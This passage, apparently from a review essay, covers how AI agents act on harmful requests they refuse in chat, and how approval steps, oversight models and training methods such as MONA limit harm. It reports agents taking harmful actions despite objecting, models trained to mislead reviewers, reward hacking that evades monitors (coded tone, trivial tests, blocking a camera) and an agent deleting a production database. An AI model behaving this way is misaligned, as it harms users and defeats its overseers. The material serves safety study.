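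In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls. Under the neutral prompt, this reduced leaks by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model, but had no detectable effect on how often models attempted forbidden calls. The experiment could not reliably have detected a reduction smaller than about 10 points. It was also poorly suited to testing whether blocking deters attempts, because models learned of the blocking only when the software denied a call, and by then the attempt had already counted against them. A model that stopped after its first denial would have scored no better than one that kept trying.

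The result therefore leaves open whether a model would make fewer attempts if it knew about an approval step beforehand. It does show that blocking can prevent harm without making the model safer. A company that sees no leaks for six months should check how many calls its software blocked before concluding that it can remove the block.

### The same requests with and without tools

The GAP benchmark gives every model tools, so it can't show what the same model would have done as an adviser. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested models both with and without tools, using 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request came in three versions: a chat message without tools, one with tools available, and one with tools and added pressure to comply. A program checked the models' tool calls against twenty forbidden actions.

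Their main measure starts from the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = (requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe call with tools) / (all requests refused in chat)

The divergence figure covers only requests that the model refused in chat, so a model that rarely refuses anything can't distort it. Across five open-weight models, divergence ranged from 10% to 52% when the models had tools and the requests used ordinary wording. Under added pressure, it reached 66% for Qwen3-14B.

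Chat refusal rates poorly predicted which model would act safely. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 70B refused similar shares of harmful requests in chat (75% and 76%), but their divergence rates were 52% and 23%. Command R 7B refused only 67% in chat, yet its divergence was just 10%. Part of its advantage was again that it rarely used tools. It called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

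Safety instructions in the system prompt reduced divergence in every model, but by different amounts. Divergence fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

The experiment's chat prompts did not mention tools, while the other versions asked for particular tools. This weakens the comparison between advisers and actors, because a model might have responded to the changed wording rather than to its new ability to act.

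*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated these influences by keeping each harmful request the same and changing the surrounding conditions step by step for eight open-weight models. Telling a model it was an agent, without giving it tools, made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once the relevant tools were visible, even though the models were instructed to answer in prose. When the researchers removed a conflicting instruction to call tools, this step accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall. Most of the remaining fall came when they told the models to carry out the action.

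Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell from 94% in plain chat to 78% for explicit action, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 94% to 10%. Some of the difference may come from the scoring, because a second model judged the chat replies while a program detected tool calls. Even so, the whole gap is hard to attribute to the wording of the request, and merely having tools available changed how the models behaved.

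### What changes inside the model

Both groups also examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt. Researchers can compare activations for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction that separates the two, then measure how strongly a new prompt registers along it. Gupta and colleagues treated this measurement as a refusal signal. The signal weakened in four of their five models when tools were present. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Given one unsafe run and one safe run, the unsafe one would have the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

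Restoring the signal to its level in chat reversed between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls in four models, which suggests that its weakening was not the whole cause. In Gemma it reversed 90%, almost always because the model stopped calling tools. At least 80% of the calls that the adjusted models still made were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

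Rodríguez and colleagues found that the models' activations still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. The models apparently represented the harm, but a request had to be more harmful than in chat before they refused it. The difference was largest for requests that registered as mildly harmful, which the models usually refused in chat but often acted on with tools. This suggests that teaching a model to recognise harm better may not be enough, because the failure is at least partly in turning recognition into refusal.

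### Whether training in text carries over

Developers have mostly trained models to refuse by rewarding or correcting the text the models write. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that a model may choose its words and its tool calls through partly separate processes, so training one only partly changes the other. They present this as a hypothesis because their benchmark measures only behaviour.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, trained models to refuse in text and then measured their tool calls. They used seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and a single tool that fetched a web page. Before training, the models called the tool on between 8% and 90% of harmful requests, and they wrote a refusal alongside about a third of those calls.

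The training set contained 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. It included no tool calls, and its harmful requests did not overlap with those in the test. Harmful calls fell in three models, by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three still used the tool for at least 94% of legitimate requests.

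Training a model to refuse in text can therefore also affect its actions, but the transfer was incomplete. The share of harmful requests on which Hermes-3 called the tool fell by 55 points, from 85% to roughly 30%.

The other four models gave no clean result. One became less willing to use the tool for legitimate requests, two stopped using it for such requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, and their tool could read a page but could not change anything. Their experiment shows that transfer is possible but gives no reliable estimate of how much a developer should expect.

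It also shows why testing tool calls alone would be a mistake. Mistral-7B called the tool on only 8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. When it didn't call the tool, it often answered from what it had learned in training, and 65% of those answers were harmful. A test of tool calls alone would have made it look like the safest of the seven.

These results leave the dispute over tool AI unsettled. If models act on requests they would refuse in chat because their training contained too few examples of tool use, developers may be able to close the gap with better training. The gap would then reflect how companies have built models so far rather than a permanent difference between advising and acting. Rodríguez and colleagues could not determine which stage of training produces the gap. Experiments on refusing harmful requests also do not test whether an agent will stop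 when told to, or notice that a harmless-looking snapshot is the only backup.

### Results for newer models

Many of the models in these experiments were small or superseded by late 2026. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of 30 models in *Lumen-bench*, all released between 2024 and 2026, including small open-weight models and several commercial ones. They wrote workplace requests that were clearly wrong but did not resemble attacks, such as asking an assistant to exclude job applicants on discriminatory grounds. They gave each model these requests in five languages, with and without ethical instructions and under several kinds of social pressure.

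Across 194,400 trials, the models made 16,822 calls that could have changed something and had meaningful content. In 8.6% of these cases, the model refused or objected on ethical grounds while taking a harmful action. These roughly 1,440 cases make up less than 1% of all trials, and Llama-3.1-8B alone produced around 600 of them. The rate is uncertain because another model assigned the labels. The researchers used a small sample checked by a person to correct for its errors and estimated the rate at 13%, with a range from 5% to 24%. When they replayed the calls in a simulated company, 69% of those that came with an objection changed the company's records or settings.

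GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 made no such calls in about 6,500 trials each. Bonás and colleagues could rule out inability as the reason for Gemini's result, because Gemini also completed all 110 legitimate tasks in a matched control. That result is the best evidence that a capable model can refrain in action and remain useful. The trials don't show that GPT-5.2's problems were fixed in GPT-5.4, since the two models faced different tests and the GAP benchmark used prompts designed to defeat refusals.

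A newer model can improve in what it writes without becoming safer in what it does. In *RAIL Guard* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3 did better than GPT-5.2 on the content of its replies but worse on its tool calls, with unsafe tool execution at 16.8% compared with 8.0%. The paper suggests that optimising GPT-5.3 for agentic coding made it more willing to call tools of every kind. Claude Sonnet 4.6's written refusals, by contrast, corresponded well to its actions, and a safeguard that evaluated only its text left an unsafe execution rate of 2.4%.

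The way researchers identify a model's stated decision can also exaggerate the gap. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), two models' actions appeared to contradict their conclusions 22% to 26% of the time when a program searched free text for those conclusions. The rate fell to between 0.7% and 1.8% when the models marked each decision with an explicit tag. The GAP benchmark also searches text for refusals, but its results matched another model's judgements 97% of the time, and most of the disagreements were refusals that the search had missed. These errors are therefore more likely to make its count of divergent cases too low than too high.

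These findings are compatible if a statement about the next action is better evidence than a general promise. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) describes models that expressed strong commitment to their rules in every run, then broke them under pressure in 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. Asking a model whether it would follow the rules would not have identified the runs in which it broke them. A reviewer can check a specific statement such as "I will now delete this snapshot."

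### Testing advisers and actors separately

AI companies already report some tests of chat and agents separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports that they gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks at a comparable rate. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, Claude Sonnet 5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4.6 overall on general safety tests. It refused malicious coding requests much more reliably, but also refused legitimate ones more often.

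OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests in agentic settings more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. The overview lists this separately from the model's responses to challenging requests in general, but gives no figure for how often the model would act on a request it refuses in chat.

Separate refusal rates for chat and tool use don't give that figure. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in chat and 90% with tools. It may fail on the same tenth both times, or it may act on requests that it refused in chat. Distinguishing these cases requires testing the same requests in both settings. None of the matched experiments described here included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, so the size of the gap in those models is unknown. The older results justify measuring the gap but are not enough to estimate it.

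An adviser's good performance in chat is useful evidence about the advice it will give a company, but weak evidence about the tool calls it would make if given credentials. Before granting them, the company should test the model in a sandbox with the tools and system prompt it will actually use, and count attempted calls as well as completed ones. The test should include legitimate tasks, so that a model can't pass by doing nothing. It also has to cover the languages that users will write in. Even with ethical instructions, Llama-3.1-8B took harmful actions on 1% of the English requests in Lumen-bench and 40% of the Hindi ones.

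## How much protection an approval step can give

A company can estimate how often an agent will propose something harmful by testing it in a sandbox, but the rate is unlikely to be zero. The company adds an approval step to stop the harmful proposals that remain. Several simple models help estimate how much protection this step gives. The protection depends on how common harmful plans are, how much damage they would do, what the reviewer knows, whether the reviewer can do more than approve or reject a plan, and how the developer trained the planner.

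### A reviewer who never makes a mistake

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *U*, which may be positive or negative. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Being switched off is worth 0. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the person, but it doesn't know *U*, and the person does.

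Without asking, the robot can do no better than the larger of 0 and E[*U*], the average value of acting. If it asks, the person allows the action only when *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. This is never less:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose an agent's plans gain a company 10 with probability 0.9 and lose it 100 with probability 0.1. The three choices are then worth:

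- acting unreviewed: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1
- doing nothing: 0
- proposing and waiting: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

Without review, the company should not use this agent at all. With perfect review, each plan is worth 9 on average, because the reviewer approves every plan that would gain and rejects every plan that would lose 100, so those plans count as 0. Perfect review adds value unless the plans are all good or all bad, in which case the company could decide without looking at them.

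Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied whether a machine would disable its off switch. Almost any goal gives it a reason to, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. But a machine that is unsure what the person wants can treat a "no" as evidence that the action was bad, and so has a reason to keep the switch working.

The benefit comes entirely from the link between the person's answer and *U*. If the machine were switched off at random, waiting would never be better than deciding for itself whether to act or stop. A machine that is certain of *U* also learns nothing from asking, and if it expects the person to make mistakes, it does better by not asking. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

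Designers can't avoid this problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. When the researchers gave the robot more uncertainty than its evidence justified, it was more likely to wait but produced less value. The loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

The result depends on strong assumptions: the person and the machine have the same goal, the person knows *U*, asking has no drawbacks, there is only one decision, and the machine has no other way to learn about *U*. An agent with different goals would lack this reason to wait. A harness can make it wait, so a company can benefit from review without the agent's cooperation, provided the agent can't bypass the harness. But the company still needs a reviewer who knows *U*, and an engineer who reads step six of the storage plan does not know what the snapshot contains.

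### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Now suppose the reviewer approves 97% of good plans and rejects a share *c* of harmful ones. This share is the catch rate. The value of a reviewed plan becomes:

0.9 × 10 × 0.97 − 0.1 × 100 × (1 − *c*) = 8.73 − 10 × (1 − *c*)

A catch rate of 90% gives a value of 7.73, which is most of the benefit of perfect review, while a catch rate of 15% gives 0.23. Below about 12.7%, the value is negative and the company would be better off with no agent.

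A weak approval step can increase harm if it persuades people to grant execution authority that they would otherwise have withheld. In the 15% case, the company uses the agent only because it has a reviewer, since the agent would lose money without one. But the reviewer lets through 85% of the harmful plans, so 8.5% of all proposals do damage that would not have happened without the agent.

The table varies the share of harmful plans and the size of the loss, while holding the gain from a good plan at 10 and its chance of approval at 97%. The last column gives the catch rate above which review is better than both using the agent without review and not using it.

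| Harmful plans | Loss from each | Value unreviewed | Value at 15% catch rate | Value at 90% catch rate | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | −1.00 | 0.23 | 7.73 | 12.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 8.90 | 8.75 | 9.50 | 29.7% |
| 30% | 100 | −23.00 | −18.71 | 3.79 | 77.4% |
| 10% | 20 | 7.00 | 7.03 | 8.53 | 13.5% |
| 10% | 1,000 | −91.00 | −76.27 | −1.27 | 91.3% |

When only one plan in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer that catches 15% of harmful plans is slightly worse than no reviewer. Rejecting 3% of the good plans costs about 0.30 per plan submitted, while catching the harmful ones saves only 0.15. If one plan in ten is harmful and each harmful plan costs 1,000, even a reviewer that catches 90% of them leaves the company worse off than if it had no agent. If each costs 10,000, the reviewer would have to catch 99.1% of them for the company to break even.

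The same reviewer may therefore be good enough for an agent that tidies log files but far too weak for one that can delete the only copy of a database. Limiting the damage can help about as much as improving the reviewer. If the catch rate stays at 15%, reducing the loss from 100 to 20 raises the value of a plan from 0.23 to 7.03. Raising the catch rate to 90% while the loss stays at 100 raises it to 7.73. Narrower permissions or a separate backup might reduce the loss that much without requiring a more attentive reviewer.

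Averages also don't show how the risk grows with the number of plans. Over 50 plans, the chance that at least one harmful plan gets through is about 40% with the 90% reviewer and 99% with the 15% reviewer, if the reviewer's mistakes are independent. When a single harmful plan would close the business, this chance matters more than the average. The calculation also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. If each review cost 0.23, using the agent with the 15% reviewer would be no better than having no agent.

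Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also modelled a person who makes mistakes, but less often as the stakes rise. In their formula, the probability of approval is 1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where *U* is the plan's value and a larger β means a noisier reviewer. Under this formula, a reviewer who approves 97% of plans worth 10 would approve fewer than one in a trillion plans that lose 100.

It is plausible that reviewers make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but only if they can see the stakes. An engineer who approves step six because the snapshot looks worthless is no less likely to make that mistake when the loss is large. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the formula for human error and works out the robot's best choice for any belief and any pattern of error. That choice depends on only five statistics. This more general version suits approval steps better because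 it allows for reviewers who miss the worst plans.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

A reviewer may know things that the agent doesn't, and the agent may know things that the reviewer doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which a user wants an assistant to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system. The assistant knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

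| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks for approval but doesn't say which code it wants to run, the user has to guess. On the old system the average value is −1, so the user refuses. On the new system it is +2, so the user approves. The overall average is 1.

The assistant could instead ask only about new-version code and run old-version code without asking, because the worst old-version code can do is fail harmlessly. This raises the average to 7/4. Always waiting for approval can therefore be the wrong policy, even when the reviewer is rational and the assistant wants only to help.

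A better remedy is for the assistant to report which code it has. The user can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, nothing is lost by letting the other side make every decision. This is a good argument for including the agent's evidence in approval requests along with its command.

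Partial communication has less predictable effects. It never lowers the best result the two sides can achieve together, but reaching that result can require the assistant to ask less often. The same can happen when the user knows more. Giving the reviewer some extra information therefore won't necessarily make a helpful agent defer more.

Garber and colleagues still assume that asking carries no penalty. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) analyses a repeated version in which asking and overseeing can both carry one. At each step the agent either acts or asks, while the person either trusts or oversees. The person can change the action only if the agent asks and the person oversees. Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains from acting more independently can't make the person worse off by doing so.

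The main condition is that whenever either side gains by changing its own behaviour, a single shared score rises by the same amount. Overman and Bayati treat this as a specification that designers should meet by setting suitable costs and penalties, and don't claim that it holds naturally.

In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the agent learned to ask for oversight near the lava, and the simulated person learned to provide it there. Violations fell to zero, even though the person's corrections were random moves that avoided the lava. The approach also reduced safety violations in simulated office and household tasks, where one language model played the agent and another played the person. The experiments show that two learning systems can coordinate on when to review, but not that a busy employee would learn to do the same.

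### A reviewer who can only accept or reject

In the models so far, the proposal is fixed. But a planner chooses what to propose, which can give it power even over a reviewer who understands the plan perfectly.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies referendums on public spending. Officials propose a budget, and voters either accept it or get a fallback set by law. The officials want to spend as much as possible and know what the voters want, so they propose the largest budget that a majority will accept over the fallback.

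Suppose plans lie on a line, with the status quo at 0, the reviewer's ideal at 1 and the proposer's ideal at 3. If the reviewer judges a plan only by its distance from 1, then 2 is as good as 0. A reviewer who approves ties will accept any plan from 0 to 2, so the proposer offers 2. The reviewer has a veto, knows everything and makes no mistakes, but ends up no better off than under the status quo.

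In the storage example, the numbers could be terabytes deleted. The company would like to delete one terabyte of obvious junk, while a planner whose training rewarded savings might favour deleting three. The planner could then propose deleting two, which the company would prefer to paying the current bill.

A worse status quo strengthens the proposer. If the status quo were at −1, the reviewer would accept anything up to 3, and the proposer would get everything it wanted. An agent that proposes a repair during an outage has this advantage, because the outage continues if the reviewer rejects the repair.

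Romer and Rosenthal concluded from this that voters can be better off if officials may raise some tax without asking them, because the officials can then no longer threaten them with no service at all. Similarly, a company could let its agent delete half a terabyte of known junk without approval. The status quo would then be 0.5, and the reviewer would refuse any plan above 1.5.

The planner's power comes from being the only source of proposals. A reviewer who can edit the plan, as users of Claude's Plan Mode can, changes the 2 to a 1. Asking the same planner for alternatives may achieve much less, because a planner with information about the reviewer's preferences can offer 2, 2.5 and 3. Adding a second planner would help if each planner gained from having its own plan chosen. One could offer 1.5 to beat the other's 2, and further undercutting would move the proposals towards 1. Two copies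 of the same model might not compete this way.

A reviewer also gains if the proposer can't tell which plans the reviewer will reject. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) extends Romer and Rosenthal's model to this case and lets the proposer offer a menu of options. It shows that when a veto is a serious enough threat, the proposer does best with a wide menu, from which the reviewer often gets their first choice. Under other conditions, the proposer offers only its own favourite. Asking for alternatives is therefore likely to work better for a reviewer who is known to reject plans than for one who almost never does.

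Romer and Rosenthal assumed a single vote with no second proposal. A user who rejects an agent's plan can usually get another within a minute, so the prospect of being left with the status quo puts much less pressure on them to approve. The model also requires a planner that systematically prefers a different outcome from the reviewer, so it doesn't describe an agent that has misjudged a snapshot.

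### Formal and real authority

A reviewer with the right to reject a plan may still have little control over what happens. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a manager and a subordinate both try to find out which of several projects is best. The manager picks the project they prefer if they learn the answer, and otherwise approves whatever an informed subordinate recommends.

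Let *m* be the probability that the manager is informed and *s* the probability that the subordinate is. The manager's favourite project is worth *B* to the manager, and the subordinate's favourite is worth a fraction *k* of that on average. Before subtracting the cost of the manager's own research, the manager's expected payoff is:

*m* × *B* + (1 − *m*) × *s* × *k* × *B*

Suppose *B* is 10, *s* is 0.9 and *k* is 0.6. A diligent manager who is informed 80% of the time gets 9.08, and the subordinate's recommendation decides the outcome in 18% of cases. An overloaded manager who is informed 10% of the time gets 5.86, and the recommendation decides it in 81% of cases. Both managers approve every project that goes ahead, so the approvals don't show who made the decision.

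The formal right is also worth much less to the overloaded manager. If the subordinate could decide alone and both stayed as well informed as before, the overloaded manager's payoff would fall by 0.36, compared with 2.88 for the diligent manager. Aghion and Tirole list urgency as another cause of lost control, because it leaves the manager no time to investigate. Having several superiors can also shift control to the subordinate.

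Approving without checking is rational in this model because the subordinate's favourite project never harms the manager. That assumption fits a contractor who prefers a slightly more expensive tool, but not an agent that may delete the only backup. Aghion and Tirole discuss a case closer to the backup example, in which one of the plausible projects would cause the manager a loss. If the subordinate can provide verifiable evidence, the manager can refuse to approve anything until that evidence rules out the harmful project.

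An engineer without time to study a whole storage plan could apply the same rule by rejecting any deletion that comes without proof of another backup. The proof would have to be something the engineer can check, such as the cloud provider's own list of backups, because the planner's assurance could be based on the same mistake as its plan.

In the model, subordinates also do better by withholding facts that would help the manager investigate if their interests differ enough from the manager's. Close supervision also leads people to put less effort into finding good projects, because a superior is likely to overrule them. It's unclear whether this second effect applies to a language model, which doesn't bear the burden of its own effort. Whether a planner leaves out inconvenient facts depends largely on what its training rewarded.

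### Training a planner to win approval

The fallible-reviewer calculation treats the catch rate as fixed, but training a planner on reviewers' decisions can lower it. If the developer rewards the planner whenever a reviewer approves its plan, training reinforces omissions that win approval, such as not mentioning the missing backup. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the planner had no prior aim to deceive.

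In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people approved more of a model's answers after it was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the answers were not necessarily more correct. On programming tasks, the evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and they accepted more wrong answers as right. Models trained on a different reward misled people far less often when they were wrong, which suggests that the imperfect reward was the main cause. The models are old, so the figures may not apply to current ones, but the incentive to mislead remains wherever a developer rewards approval that reviewers give by mistake.

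A company can't detect this problem by watching its approval rate. In the example where 10% of plans are harmful, a reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful ones approves 88% of all plans. If training made the planner so persuasive that the reviewer caught only 15%, the reviewer would approve 96% of all plans. The agent would seem to be improving while the average value of its plans fell from 7.73 to 0.23.

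In 2014 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an "approval-directed" agent, which has less incentive to interfere with its overseer. It estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. An agent that chooses actions for their results can benefit from gaining control over whoever judges it, but Christiano's agent gains nothing by interfering with the overseer later unless the overseer would rate that interference highly in advance.

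The drawback is that the agent acts only on ideas that look good to the overseer. If it finds a brilliant chess move that the overseer would consider a blunder, it won't play it. Christiano thought developers could relax this limit gradually by starting with simple agents and making overseers more capable as the agents improved. He also expected failures to be milder, since a careless overseer would get careless work rather than a machine pursuing the wrong goal.

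Overseers would have to rate actions by how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, and the agent drives. If a safe detour would get 0.995 because it is nearly as good as a safe crossing, the agent takes the detour. A reviewer who can only say yes or no can't express how much better one action is than another.

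Approval-directed agents remain vulnerable to errors in the ratings. An agent that searches widely enough will find actions that the overseer overrates, much as a search through possible futures can find Armstrong's siren worlds, which look good but are actually bad. This is less likely when the overseer rates one action at a time instead of long sequences. It also helps if the overseer is more capable than the process that generates the options and can see everything the agent knows.

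### Rewarding foresight instead of results

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a related idea into a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes more than one step to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose each action for its immediate reward plus all the rewards expected to follow. MONA removes the later rewards and replaces them with an overseer's forecast:

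- ordinary training: reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps
- MONA: reward for this step + the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be

If a developer rewards the storage agent for how far the monthly bill falls, ordinary training reinforces every step that contributed to the fall, including deleting the snapshot and perhaps wording the final report so that nobody notices the deletion. With MONA, the overseer scores each step by how sensible it looks in advance, and the later fall in the bill does not affect the score. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a trick that would only benefit it later, even one the overseer could not detect.

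Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, thorough tests. With MONA, the model earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code, although the scores available for each step were the same.

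In the loan experiment, a model rewrote each application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten version whether to lend. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not detect this. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

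The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a small grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. Agents trained with a long planning horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, but an agent trained with MONA did not. When the researchers made the overseer's forecasts less accurate, the MONA agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but it still succeeded without cheating over a range of horizons.

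The method depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval. In a variation of the loan experiment, the researchers had a fixed copy of a model make the loan decision on each rewritten application and used the result as the score. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through tone, because the fixed model responded to it. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer approves a step only if it would help the overseer complete the task personally. In the least safe, the overseer waits for the real result and rewards that, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

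MONA doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, the model could still have written code that returned the expected answer to each test. An agent also still has an incentive to make its current step look better to the overseer than it is, the same problem Wen and colleagues found. If a developer treats the whole eight-step storage plan as one step, MONA therefore gives no protection against a misleading combination inside it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough that the overseer can judge each one accurately and none can do unacceptable damage alone.

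MONA may also make agents less capable. The MONA paper cites AlphaGo's "Move 37", a winning move that first looked like a mistake to expert players. An overseer would probably have given it a low score, so an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. But MONA is less restrictive than copying an expert. In theory, if the approval reflects how well an expert could continue after each step, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

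In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because those systems were weak and did mostly low-stakes work. The point about low stakes is less convincing now that some companies give coding agents access to production databases.

The main experiments used approval that was already available or easy to calculate, but a real developer would probably have to train a model to provide it. Heath (2026) tried this in the grid setting in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In the original team's released data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs under ordinary training. Under MONA with exact approval, it never cheated and did the task properly 99.9% of the time. With Heath's best learned approver, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

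Heath trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might make them competent or bring the cheating back. An agent that usually fails has few opportunities to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

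## How agent systems keep planning apart from execution

The calculations about approval assume that an agent waits for a reviewer's answer, so something has to make it wait. In the storage bill example, the company could do this in four ways. It could instruct the agent not to delete anything before approval, leave deletion out of the agent's tools, or give the agent a read-only cloud token. It could also run the agent in a separate process that has to send every request to a second program, which holds the real token.

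An instruction doesn't change what an agent is able to do, as with OWASP's mail assistant. Withholding a tool works even when the model ignores its instructions, unless another tool, often a command line, can do the same thing. Withholding credentials prevents that workaround because the cloud provider refuses the request whichever tool sent it. Using a separate process for execution lets other software inspect each request before it is carried out.

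### Read-only planning and the handoff

Microsoft's *Separate planning, reasoning, and execution*, a training unit on using coding agents with GitHub, describes a design in which a planning agent gets tools that can read the code but not change it. The agent puts its plan, without any code, in a pull request, a page where developers discuss a proposed change. Reviewers amend the plan there and must approve it before the work passes to an implementation agent or the program running the agents turns on the tools it had withheld. Microsoft advises developers to treat an instruction not to edit as guidance, and a list of permitted tools as enforcement.

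In a second version, the agent submits its plan and its first code together, and GitHub blocks merging until reviewers approve. Microsoft recommends the plan-first version for production systems and changes that are hard to reverse, and the combined version for lower-risk work where speed matters. The combined version is tolerable for software because unmerged code normally changes nothing for users. In the storage cleanup, however, deleting a snapshot changes the account at once, so only the plan-first version would give a reviewer a chance to save the backup.

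Some current coding agents ask the user to approve a plan before they carry it out. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026. One of them, the coding agent Devin, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished pull request. Claude's Plan Mode also waits for the user to accept a plan.

Many products also let users write standing rules in ordinary language, for example in the CLAUDE.md file that Claude Code reads. Wang and colleagues point out that the model has to interpret and follow these rules itself, so text that misleads the model can also make it break the rules.

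Read-only planning is weakest just after approval. In Microsoft's scheme, approval turns on the agent's tools but doesn't restrict them to the approved steps. If the company approves the eight-step storage plan and then gives the agent a token that can delete any disk in the account, the only limit on what the agent deletes is again an instruction. Wang and colleagues trace one accident to credentials of this kind. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a development task because its configuration gave it write access to production.

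A more recent system combines tool restrictions with the user's own credentials. Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a service through which scientists use coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Google's Antigravity, to run large computations on shared machines. It has three levels of autonomy:

- **Assist:** the agent proposes changes and the user applies them.
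- **Approve:** the agent edits files and runs commands, but some actions need the user's consent.
- **Autopilot:** the agent acts without asking.

The default is the middle level. Agents may edit the user's project and data folders freely, but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Thareja and colleagues added this rule because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change what it was allowed to do. Agents always need consent to submit a computation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The developers have not moved any type of action to autopilot.

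Every agent runs under the user's account and with the user's token, so it can do only what the user can do, and the facility can trace each job to a person. But the scheduler cannot distinguish the agent's jobs from the user's, so the pause before submission depends on the agent software's permission settings. If an agent ran under an engineer's account, the account's limits would do little to protect the storage backup, because the engineer is allowed to delete it.

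### Editable plans with a guard on irreversible actions

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, asks for approval at both levels. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe a lead model called the Orchestrator, which directs other agents that browse the web, write code and handle files. It works as follows:

1. The Orchestrator asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes a plan as a list of steps. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it.
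2. The user can edit the steps, ask for a new plan or accept. Nothing runs until the user presses "Accept Plan" or types "accept".
3. During execution, the Orchestrator repeatedly checks whether the current step is complete and whether the plan still works. If it doesn't, the Orchestrator writes a new plan and asks for approval again.
4. Before each action, a component called the action guard decides whether the user has to approve it.

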